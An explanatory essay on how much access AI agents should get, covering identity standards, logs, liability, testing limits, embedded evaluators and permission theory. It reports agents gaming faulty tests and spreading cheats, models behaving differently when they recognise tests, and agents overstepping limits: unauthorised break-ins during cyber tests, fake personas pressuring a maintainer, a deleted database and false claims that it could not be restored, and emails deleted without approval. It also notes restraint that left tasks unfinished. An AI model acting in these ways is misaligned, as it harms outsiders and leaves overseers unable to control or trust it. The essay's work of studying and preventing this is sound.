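NIST has done much of the public work on agent identity, and supporters of every approach can use it. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would link each agent to a specific user, record the agent's actions under the agent's own identity, and track where its prompts and data came from. It would begin with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with working examples its engineers built from commercially available technology.

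The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Fisher and Galluzzo drew on these responses for the August post and promised a second post on the principles of identity and authorisation that a durable agent system needs. NIST published the second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy.

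NIST also supports least privilege rather than broad access. The August post lists overly broad access among the poor practices that security specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. It warns that an agent with such access may use unexpected tools or data and delete entire datasets. Even an agent with strict limits may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access, much as OpenClaw found the OpenAI key. Separate identities are as useful for limiting agents as for holding people accountable, because a service cannot apply special limits to an agent it cannot tell apart from its user.

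### Logs and backups outside the agent's reach

A log is useful as evidence only if the agent, or an attacker controlling it, cannot rewrite it. One common protection is a hash chain. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if anyone alters the data, and each new log entry includes the fingerprint of the one before:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

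Here H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. The forger could recalculate every later fingerprint, but the last one would then differ from any copy that an auditor had saved elsewhere. The auditor can therefore detect tampering but not prevent it, and can't detect it if the agent can also change the saved copy.

OpenClaw stores its session logs on the computer where it runs, so an agent with full control of that computer could delete them. An organisation has to send the logs and backups to a separate system where the agent's credentials don't allow it to change them. Even broad access must therefore exclude the ability to erase logs and backups, because these are the safeguards that are supposed to justify it.

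An intact log may also not show why an agent acted. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could verifiably record their intent as well as their actions. A log can prove that a model gave a certain reason for a payment, but not that this was the real reason.

### Which mistakes can people undo?

How much an organisation can recover depends on what the agent did.

| Action | How people can respond | What they may not recover |
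|---|---|---|
| Introduces a bug into a program | Restore an earlier version | Losses the bug caused while the program ran |
| Deletes a database | Restore a backup | Changes since the last backup |
| Pays the wrong supplier | Ask the bank or the supplier to return the money | Whatever they do not return |
| Publishes a password | Replace the password | Anything that intruders read or took before then |
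| Sends a patient's records to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete them | The patient's privacy |

Steinberger works mostly with code, where mistakes are often easy to correct. He seldom restores an earlier version and prefers to tell the agent to fix the problem, because "If I roll back everything, it will just take longer." This approach makes sense for a program with a complete history of its changes, but it is little help with an email that somebody has already read.

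Recovery reduces the size of the loss. If L is the initial loss, r is the fraction that the organisation can restore and C is the cost of restoring it, then

remaining loss = (1 − r) × L + C

Suppose an agent saves $20,000 of staff time a year but could destroy records worth $1,000,000. Without backups, the principal would break even at a 2% annual chance of losing all the records. If restoring from backups costs $10,000 and recovers 98% of the records' value, the loss falls to $30,000 and the break-even chance rises to about 67%. Good backups can therefore justify broad access even when the principal knows very little about how the agent will behave.

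If the risk is instead that the agent leaks the records, r is zero because backups cannot make them confidential again. If a leak would also cost $1,000,000, the break-even chance is again about 2%. The case for broad access is therefore much stronger for permission to change data than for permission to read it, although people often think of reading as safer.

The organisation also has to notice the damage in time. In Bradshaw's scenario, the agent worked for two weeks before the auditors raised the alarm. Restoring the company's records from before the first bad order would also erase two weeks of legitimate purchases, which staff would have to re-enter. If the company kept backups for only ten days, it would have no clean copy left.

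### Who pays?

An agent cannot compensate anyone because, as Ma points out in the Bloomberg Government article, it has no legal personhood, owns no assets and cannot be sued in its own name. This matters most when an agent resembles a *trustee*, someone with standing authority to manage another person's affairs. A trustee has a *fiduciary* duty, a legal obligation to act loyally for the beneficiary, and may answer to people who never chose the arrangement. OpenClaw has similar standing authority and discretion, because a timer starts it working toward its goals while its owner sleeps. But its only equivalent of a fiduciary duty is a set of instructions in its prompt, which no court can currently enforce. Ma also asks which legal steps, such as signing a contract, will still need a person and which a certified log of the agent's actions could satisfy.

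Victims therefore have to seek redress from the people and companies behind the agent. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case may help clarify what a developer owes outsiders. But because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, the case may do little to clarify what a business owes when it uses another company's model with a third company's tools.

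The European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as some that employers use to select job applicants, to keep automatic records and allow human oversight. Those requirements would supply part of what accountability needs. However, The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Many agents will fall outside the high-risk category anyway. Until the duties apply, victims have to rely mainly on older law, such as contract and negligence law.

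Liability also affects how much access principals grant in the first place. Let q be the share of outsiders' losses that the principal expects to pay. The principal's expected cost is then

p × (principal's own loss + q × outsiders' losses)

Suppose an agent brings a company $20,000 a year and has a 5% annual chance of a failure that would cost the company $100,000 and its customers $900,000. The expected total harm is $50,000 a year, which exceeds the benefit. If the company expects to pay its customers nothing, its own expected cost is $5,000, and it will probably grant the agent access. It has a financial reason to refuse only if it expects to pay more than a third of the customers' losses.

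In practice, q may be low. Victims may never learn that an agent leaked their data, or which agent it was. A person who runs OpenClaw at home may be unable to pay for the harm it does to everyone in their address book. Those people never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from the agent. Separate identities and good logs can raise q by helping victims find the responsible party, but victims will still go uncompensated if that party cannot pay.

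Tracing an action does not always show who is to blame. Suppose a user installs a skill containing a hidden instruction that makes the agent send the user's files to a criminal. The user chose the skill, a stranger wrote it, one company trained the model that obeyed the instruction, and another group wrote the software that carried it out. Even a perfect log of each step would not settle how to divide the cost. The principal could accept responsibility for everything the agent does. That would be simple for victims, but the principal might then pay for a fault that only the model's developer could have fixed.

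A unique identity and a complete log make an agent easier to investigate, but they do not make it behave better, because agents do not fear dismissal as employees do. Liability can still influence the company that decides what the agent may do. If that company expects to pay for every failure and cannot tell how likely one is, its surest protection is to reduce the agent's access.

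## Can testing or inspection show that an agent is trustworthy?

A company that cannot tell how often an agent will fail has good reason to limit what the agent can access. The first question on which the four positions disagree is whether testing or inspection could reveal how often it will fail. People who would withhold broad access expect tests to keep missing failures that appear only in real use, so they give a good test result little weight. Supporters of task-level permissions don't need to settle the question, because they design their limits to hold whether or not the agent is trustworthy. Continuous authorisation depends on testing the most, since evidence gathered at one level of access has to predict how the agent will behave at the next. Those who favour broad access expect good models to fail rarely, and visibly enough for people to repair the damage.

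### What can be proved

The strongest assurance would be a mathematical proof that an agent never misuses its access. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether such a claim is true. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No algorithm can examine every possible program and correctly decide whether it would ever pay a stranger. If one could, it could also be used to decide whether any calculation Q that makes no payments finishes. We would write a program that runs Q and then pays a stranger, and use the algorithm to check it. The program makes the payment exactly when Q finishes, so the result would tell us whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation.

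The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. A checker can confirm that a program with no payment instruction never pays anyone, and it can return "don't know" in harder cases. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its formal specification. The software that enforces an agent's permissions is short and has a precise job, so engineers can apply similar methods to it. Progent already uses a solver to prove that a proposed policy allows nothing the old one forbade.

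Proving that the model itself behaves well is much harder. Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle, because a model with fixed weights and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible inputs, and in principle somebody could try them all. In practice there are far too many, since a model that recognises 100,000 word fragments has 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 fragments each. Good behaviour is also hard to define. A rule such as "no payment above $4,200" fits in a line of code, but nobody has a formal definition of using an accounts system well, partly because whether an invoice is genuine depends on facts outside the computer. Proofs can therefore cover the limits on an agent, but its conduct within those limits has to be tested.

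### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose an agent completes n independent test tasks without doing anything harmful. If its true chance of causing harm is p per task, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

An agent that passes a thousand trials without a failure could still fail on up to 0.3% of its tasks. If it handles 10,000 tasks a day, it would fail 30 times a day at that rate.

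| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 a day |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About one every three days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | One every 100 days |

An agent that completes 1,000 trials without failing might be perfect, but the trials cannot distinguish it from one that fails twice in every thousand tasks, so the bound is not an estimate of how often the agent fails.

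An operator can run three million trials of a software agent by running many copies at once. Judging the results is harder. At one minute per trial, one person would need about 25 working years, so in practice another program has to judge them, and any failure it misses counts as a success. If it misses half of the harmful acts, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

Even one failure in a million tasks may be too many. If an agent did 10,000 tasks a day and each failure cost $1,000,000, the expected loss would be $10,000 a day. Capping each payment at $4,200 would reduce the expected loss to $42 a day.

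### When deployment differs from the test

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the tasks the agent will face. If testers use 1,000 ordinary invoices, they learn very little about the forged ones an attacker will send. If all 1,000 trials share one configuration, they may amount to a single test of any fault in that configuration. And if the developer replaces the model, then strictly speaking, the count has to start again.

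Anthropic's search of its own records shows how unevenly failures can occur. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

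The overall rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts is of little use to a principal whose agent works in conditions where failures are more common. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, in which the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Most of the other transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they are poor evidence about what a model does when it has access. In a different set of cyber tests, by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

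An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In that case, even three million trials would measure only how it behaves when it recognises a test, not how it behaves in real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The size of the effect depends on the model and the test, so a principal cannot apply a standard correction to the score. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

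### Average and consistent performance

A high average score can hide unreliable behaviour even when a model behaves the same way in tests and in real work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

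The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, with no mistakes in the 16 answers. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences in single-try scores became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when every try had to succeed.

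If a model's mistakes were independent, 97% accuracy would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. This clustering also makes failures easier for testers to miss. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. All the models together got that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three in 11 of 324. A tester who used one of the other three would have passed almost every model. Such shared failures also make it less likely that models from different companies will catch one another's errors.

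These failure rates would be too pessimistic for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and none of the tasks involved tools. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Most people would also distinguish miscounting mugs, which is a lapse of competence, from untrustworthiness. The distinction matters less for an agent with payment rights, because misreading a digit can send as much money to the wrong account as following a malicious instruction.

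### Agents tested alone and together

Organisations increasingly run agents in groups, but testers have mostly studied them one at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

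When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in each case, so a tester who studied only single agents would have underestimated the 94% rate more than tenfold.

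Catching cheats did not prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, then cheated themselves. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again or for the first time, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, which suggests that restarting agents between tasks may help.

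Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given that sentence. A company could easily add a similar sentence after testing an agent, without realizing it mattered.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That is a good result, but 84 clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of about 3.5%. Vaid cites an experiment by another group in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

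The experiments don't show how often this happens in real organisations. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents where cheating had spread on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Still, a principal who plans to run agents together has good reason to test them together, as Vaid recommends. For the procurement agent, that would mean testing it with the agents that read its outputs and the agents whose work it reads.

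### Reading a model's internals

If behaviour can mislead, a developer might look inside the model instead. The developer can inspect every weight and intermediate calculation, but the billions of numbers involved are hard to understand. *Interpretability* research tries to make sense of them.

One common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that researchers can try to label, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that researchers usually start with transcripts of worrying behaviour, find the features active in them and then monitor other transcripts for those features. But even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which reflect uninteresting properties such as grammar.

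In the same update, Kevin Der and colleagues tried averaging a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, an assistant wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The standard tool mainly picked out features for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version picked out a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they could be matched to the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the standard tool's features. Averaging makes the output easier to read but loses detail that an auditor looking for a single bad payment may need.

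Researchers can use such tools without fully explaining a model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes how his team shifted its focus to testable tasks relevant to safety problems in today's models. Nanda names Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

Tools that inspect a model's internal activity provide weak evidence about whether an agent is trustworthy. A warning from one can be enough to restrict an agent, but the lack of a warning is a poor reason to give it more access, because the tool may have missed the relevant activity. Most principals also can't use these tools themselves, because they reach the model over the internet and can't see its internal activity. They have to rely on the developer or on someone to whom the developer has given access.

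### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers already publish arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic argues in its August report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot see all the evidence.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can assess those by testing the model alone.

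METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has gained the deepest access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

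The first reports under high access include two by METR on Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private data, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low. It publicly disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

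Both reports concern how far AI is speeding up AI research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), is closer to the question of whether models misuse their access. They wrote it for METR under older terms, relying solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it asked for no redactions.

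OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Much of the detail is in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes several of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; to publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
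| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed for that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

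Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx thinks talking to staff is important because they point out what outsiders miss. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects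 to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz also thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because OpenAI ran it voluntarily.

Even if assessors had complete access to a developer, they could not fully establish whether a customer's agent is trustworthy. They study the model in the developer's environment, while the customer's agent has different tools, its own memory and perhaps a hundred other agents to learn from. Assessors can find a fault in the underlying model, which all customers share, but they cannot certify a particular customer's procurement agent that they have never examined.

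### How much evidence would justify more access?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready to certify AI systems. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Models may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the tests. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators.

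A principal deciding on one particular permission can set a more modest standard. Let b be the benefit of giving the agent a task and L the most it could lose on that task. After n clean trials, the 95% bound on the expected loss is about 3 × L / n per task. The permission passes this test if the benefit is larger:

n > 3 × L / b

An agent that saves $2 of staff time on each invoice needs about 6,300 clean trials if it can lose at most $4,200, and 1.5 million if it can lose up to $1,000,000. Because the number of trials needed is proportional to the possible loss, a principal can start with a loss limit low enough to test and raise it as the agent's record grows, as continuous authorisation proposes.

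Trials should count as evidence of trustworthiness only if they use the same model, tools and instructions as the real work, include deliberate attacks, and involve the other agents the agent will meet. The agent should also be unable to tell the trials from real work. Real tasks with a low limit on access are the best way to ensure this, but a higher limit may attract attackers who previously ignored the agent. Before raising the limit, the principal could therefore ask for a different kind of evidence, such as an outside assessor's finding that the model behaves the same when it believes nobody is watching.

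For the largest permissions, the formula requires more clean trials than anyone could run. If an agent that saves a hospital $2 a task could destroy the hospital's records and their backups, at a cost of $500 million, the hospital would need 750 million clean trials before granting it that access.

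## Do limits on permissions limit the harm agents can do?

A hospital that cannot run 750 million trials can instead prevent any agent from reaching both its records and its backups. As long as that limit holds, the hospital does not need to estimate how the agent will behave. All four positions depend on such limits to some degree, but supporters of task-level permissions depend on them most, because they expect limits to contain the harm even from an untrustworthy agent.

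### Gatekeeping and combination

Least privilege restricts each agent's permissions separately. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that this overlooks two sources of harm. The first is *gatekeeping*, in which an agent cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. Reviewers who list what each agent can open would rate this agent harmless.

The second is *combination*. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can publish web pages but cannot read those records. If the first agent can write to a folder that the second reads, the two together can publish the records.

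Parisel therefore proposes *least autonomy* as an addition to least privilege. A reviewer would examine what an agent could cause through its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence.

To measure this, the theory arranges a company's resources in a tree. The whole company is at level 0, its divisions are at level 1, their departments are at level 2, and individual files and systems are below that. The distance between two actions, a and b, on different resources is

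d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Each further level that the two resources share divides the basic distance by four. The distance shows how far authority stretches across an organisation, not how much money an agent could lose.

Two agents *meet* if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel treats every direct channel as two-way, because even a reply to a request can carry an injected instruction. When agents meet through a shared resource, the first agent's *influence potential* over the second is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For a direct channel, the calculation covers all the actions of both agents. If the influence potential reaches a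 threshold θ chosen by the organisation, Parisel draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. An agent's *effective autonomy* is the set of actions permitted to it and to every agent it can reach by following arrows.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are further apart than a set budget, τ.
2. The organisation has explicitly authorised every arrow.
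3. No two agents meet the test for *collusion*.

Two agents can meet that test only if one can influence the other, directly or through other agents. If so, they meet it when either can approve the other's access, or when together they can reach two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart. The agents do not have to intend anything, since an attacker or a badly designed handover could produce the same result.

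### A purchasing agent and its approver

Suppose a company's Operations division contains a Purchasing department and a Finance department. A purchasing agent writes notes about suppliers and issues purchase orders, both in Purchasing. An approval agent must release each order before the purchasing agent can issue it. The approval agent reads the supplier notes and Finance's budgets but cannot issue orders. Each agent has only the permissions its job requires, and the company has separated the two duties as an auditor would recommend.

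The agents meet through the supplier notes. The widest gap between something the purchasing agent can write and something the approval agent can read is the gap between Purchasing and Finance. The smallest unit containing both is Operations, at level 1. If the budgets are sensitive enough for F to be 1.75, then

influence potential = 1.75 × 2^−3 ≈ 0.22

When θ is 0.2, an arrow runs from the purchasing agent to the approval agent. Suppose the company has authorised this arrow and set τ at 0.5. Both agents stay within that budget, because everything they can do lies inside Operations. But they fail the collusion test, because the purchasing agent influences the agent that approves its orders.

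Parisel calls this *decision manipulation*. An attacker who controls the purchasing agent can write in the notes that a supplier has passed every check, wait for the approval and then issue the order. Neither agent exceeds its permissions at any step. Restricting the purchasing agent further would not help much, since it needs to write notes and issue orders. The company could instead have the approval agent read supplier information from a source that the purchasing agent cannot edit.

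### Warnings that persist

The theory's main result is that if a group of agents meets the collusion test at one threshold θ, it also meets the test at every lower threshold, and so does every larger group that contains it. This holds because lowering θ can add arrows but never remove them, so every existing path of influence remains. Approval rights and the areas that must stay apart do not depend on θ, and the two agents that caused the smaller group to meet the test also belong to any larger group that contains it.

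A company therefore cannot clear a warning by adding a supervising agent. It has to remove a permission, a channel or an approval right, or else raise θ. With θ at 0.25, the purchasing agent in the example would pass, but the attack would still work.

Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and has not tested it on a real one. The theory leaves out the order of events. It also sets the distance between reading a file and deleting it to zero, because both actions concern the same resource. Using the theory requires a correct map of every resource, channel and approval right, and a company whose agents share many channels might get more warnings than its staff could investigate. Still, the example shows that narrow permissions for each agent do not guarantee narrow permissions for the group.

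### How much unneeded access do agents hold?

Individual agents at many organisations already have too much access, as the Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggested, so combinations are not yet the main problem there. Direct measurements of deployed agents are scarce, and the closest ones are of older kinds of automation.

Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for privilege budgets cites a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. These workflows are scripts that run automatically on events such as a change to a program's code. A software vendor's analysis found that identities on cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. This is weaker evidence of excess, because an unused permission may still be necessary, such as an administrator's permission to restore a backup, which may be used only once in several years. Neither figure is about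 AI agents, though agents often work through the same kinds of account.

In the same paper's example of how this excess arises, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can open. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools. For a user with 50 projects, the token would cover about 2,000 combinations of tool and project, but the task requires only two.

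In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. According to Parkinson and colleagues, an access token limited to reading the public project would have prevented this.

### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Excess access would be less dangerous if agents didn't use it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use more powerful tools than they need. They built 544 simulated tasks, each offering both ordinary and more powerful tools, and counted a failure whenever an agent used a more powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. Parkinson and colleagues later used the same tasks to test privilege labels.

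Six of the eleven models failed on more than 30% of the tasks. Failure rates ranged from below 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model. Models were especially likely to choose tools that gave them administrator rights or skipped a safety check. Qwen3.5-397B chose tools with administrator rights on 42% of the tasks that offered them, tools that skipped a safety check on 46%, and tools that affected more people or systems than necessary on 13%.

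Most of these choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first on 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool on 13, and after trying two on 35. The errors were temporary and unrelated to permissions. Qwen3-8B turned to a powerful tool too early on 56.6% of tasks with the errors, but used one on only 8.1% when Parkinson and colleagues removed them. A test in which every tool works would therefore miss most of the problem.

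Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce how often it chose excessive privilege. After such training, a small Mistral model's score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of choosing excessive privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For a small Qwen model, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the choice of privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% with little effect on its general abilities.

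Restraint also left tasks unfinished. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, and then stopped and reported the problem. It completed only about a fifth of the tasks, although a second attempt with any of the ordinary tools would have worked.

These were short simulations that never required the powerful tools, so the rates may not carry over to real work. But the agents had permission to use every tool, and no access control would have blocked their choices. An organisation can prevent such choices by removing the powerful tools before the task starts.

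### A deleted database and an inbox

Real incidents are a harder test, because we can ask whether narrower permissions would have prevented each one. The answer is clearest for a July 2025 incident involving Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs for customers. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the SaaStr community for software companies, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. According to his posts on X, it nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it.

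Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Without write access to the live database, the agent could not have deleted anything there, and an agent that is building an application can usually work on a test copy of the data instead. Lemkin's instruction did not prevent the deletion because it was only text in the prompt, which the agent could disregard.

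Something similar happened with OpenClaw in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that she had asked her agent to suggest emails to delete or archive, and to wait for her approval before doing anything. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software shortened the conversation history and dropped her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and did not stop when she messaged it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

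Narrower permissions would have prevented this as well. An agent needs only read access to suggest which emails to delete, and email services such as Gmail offer that option. In the exchange Yue posted, the agent said it had saved her rule to its memory. The saved rule is another instruction that the agent could lose or ignore like the first, and saving it did not change the agent's permissions.

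### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents ran in sandboxes that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none broke out.

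In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

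The agents could do much more than AISI meant to authorize. AISI wanted them to download tools, but open internet access also let them create accounts, post messages and send files to strangers, and nobody had told them not to. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions. A list of approved websites might not have been enough, because GitHub, where the worst case took place, is also an obvious place to download tools. AISI would have needed to let agents read from GitHub without letting them post there.

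AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building finer network controls into its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Some tasks had been set up wrongly, which led agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI is adding checks for such errors, but these would remove only one reason for the behaviour, since some agents went beyond the intended task even when they had the instructions they needed.

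### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the same month had much narrower formal permissions. OpenAI was also testing how well its models could attack software, but ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could use a credential that many of them shared to install software from an internal package store, which could reach the internet.

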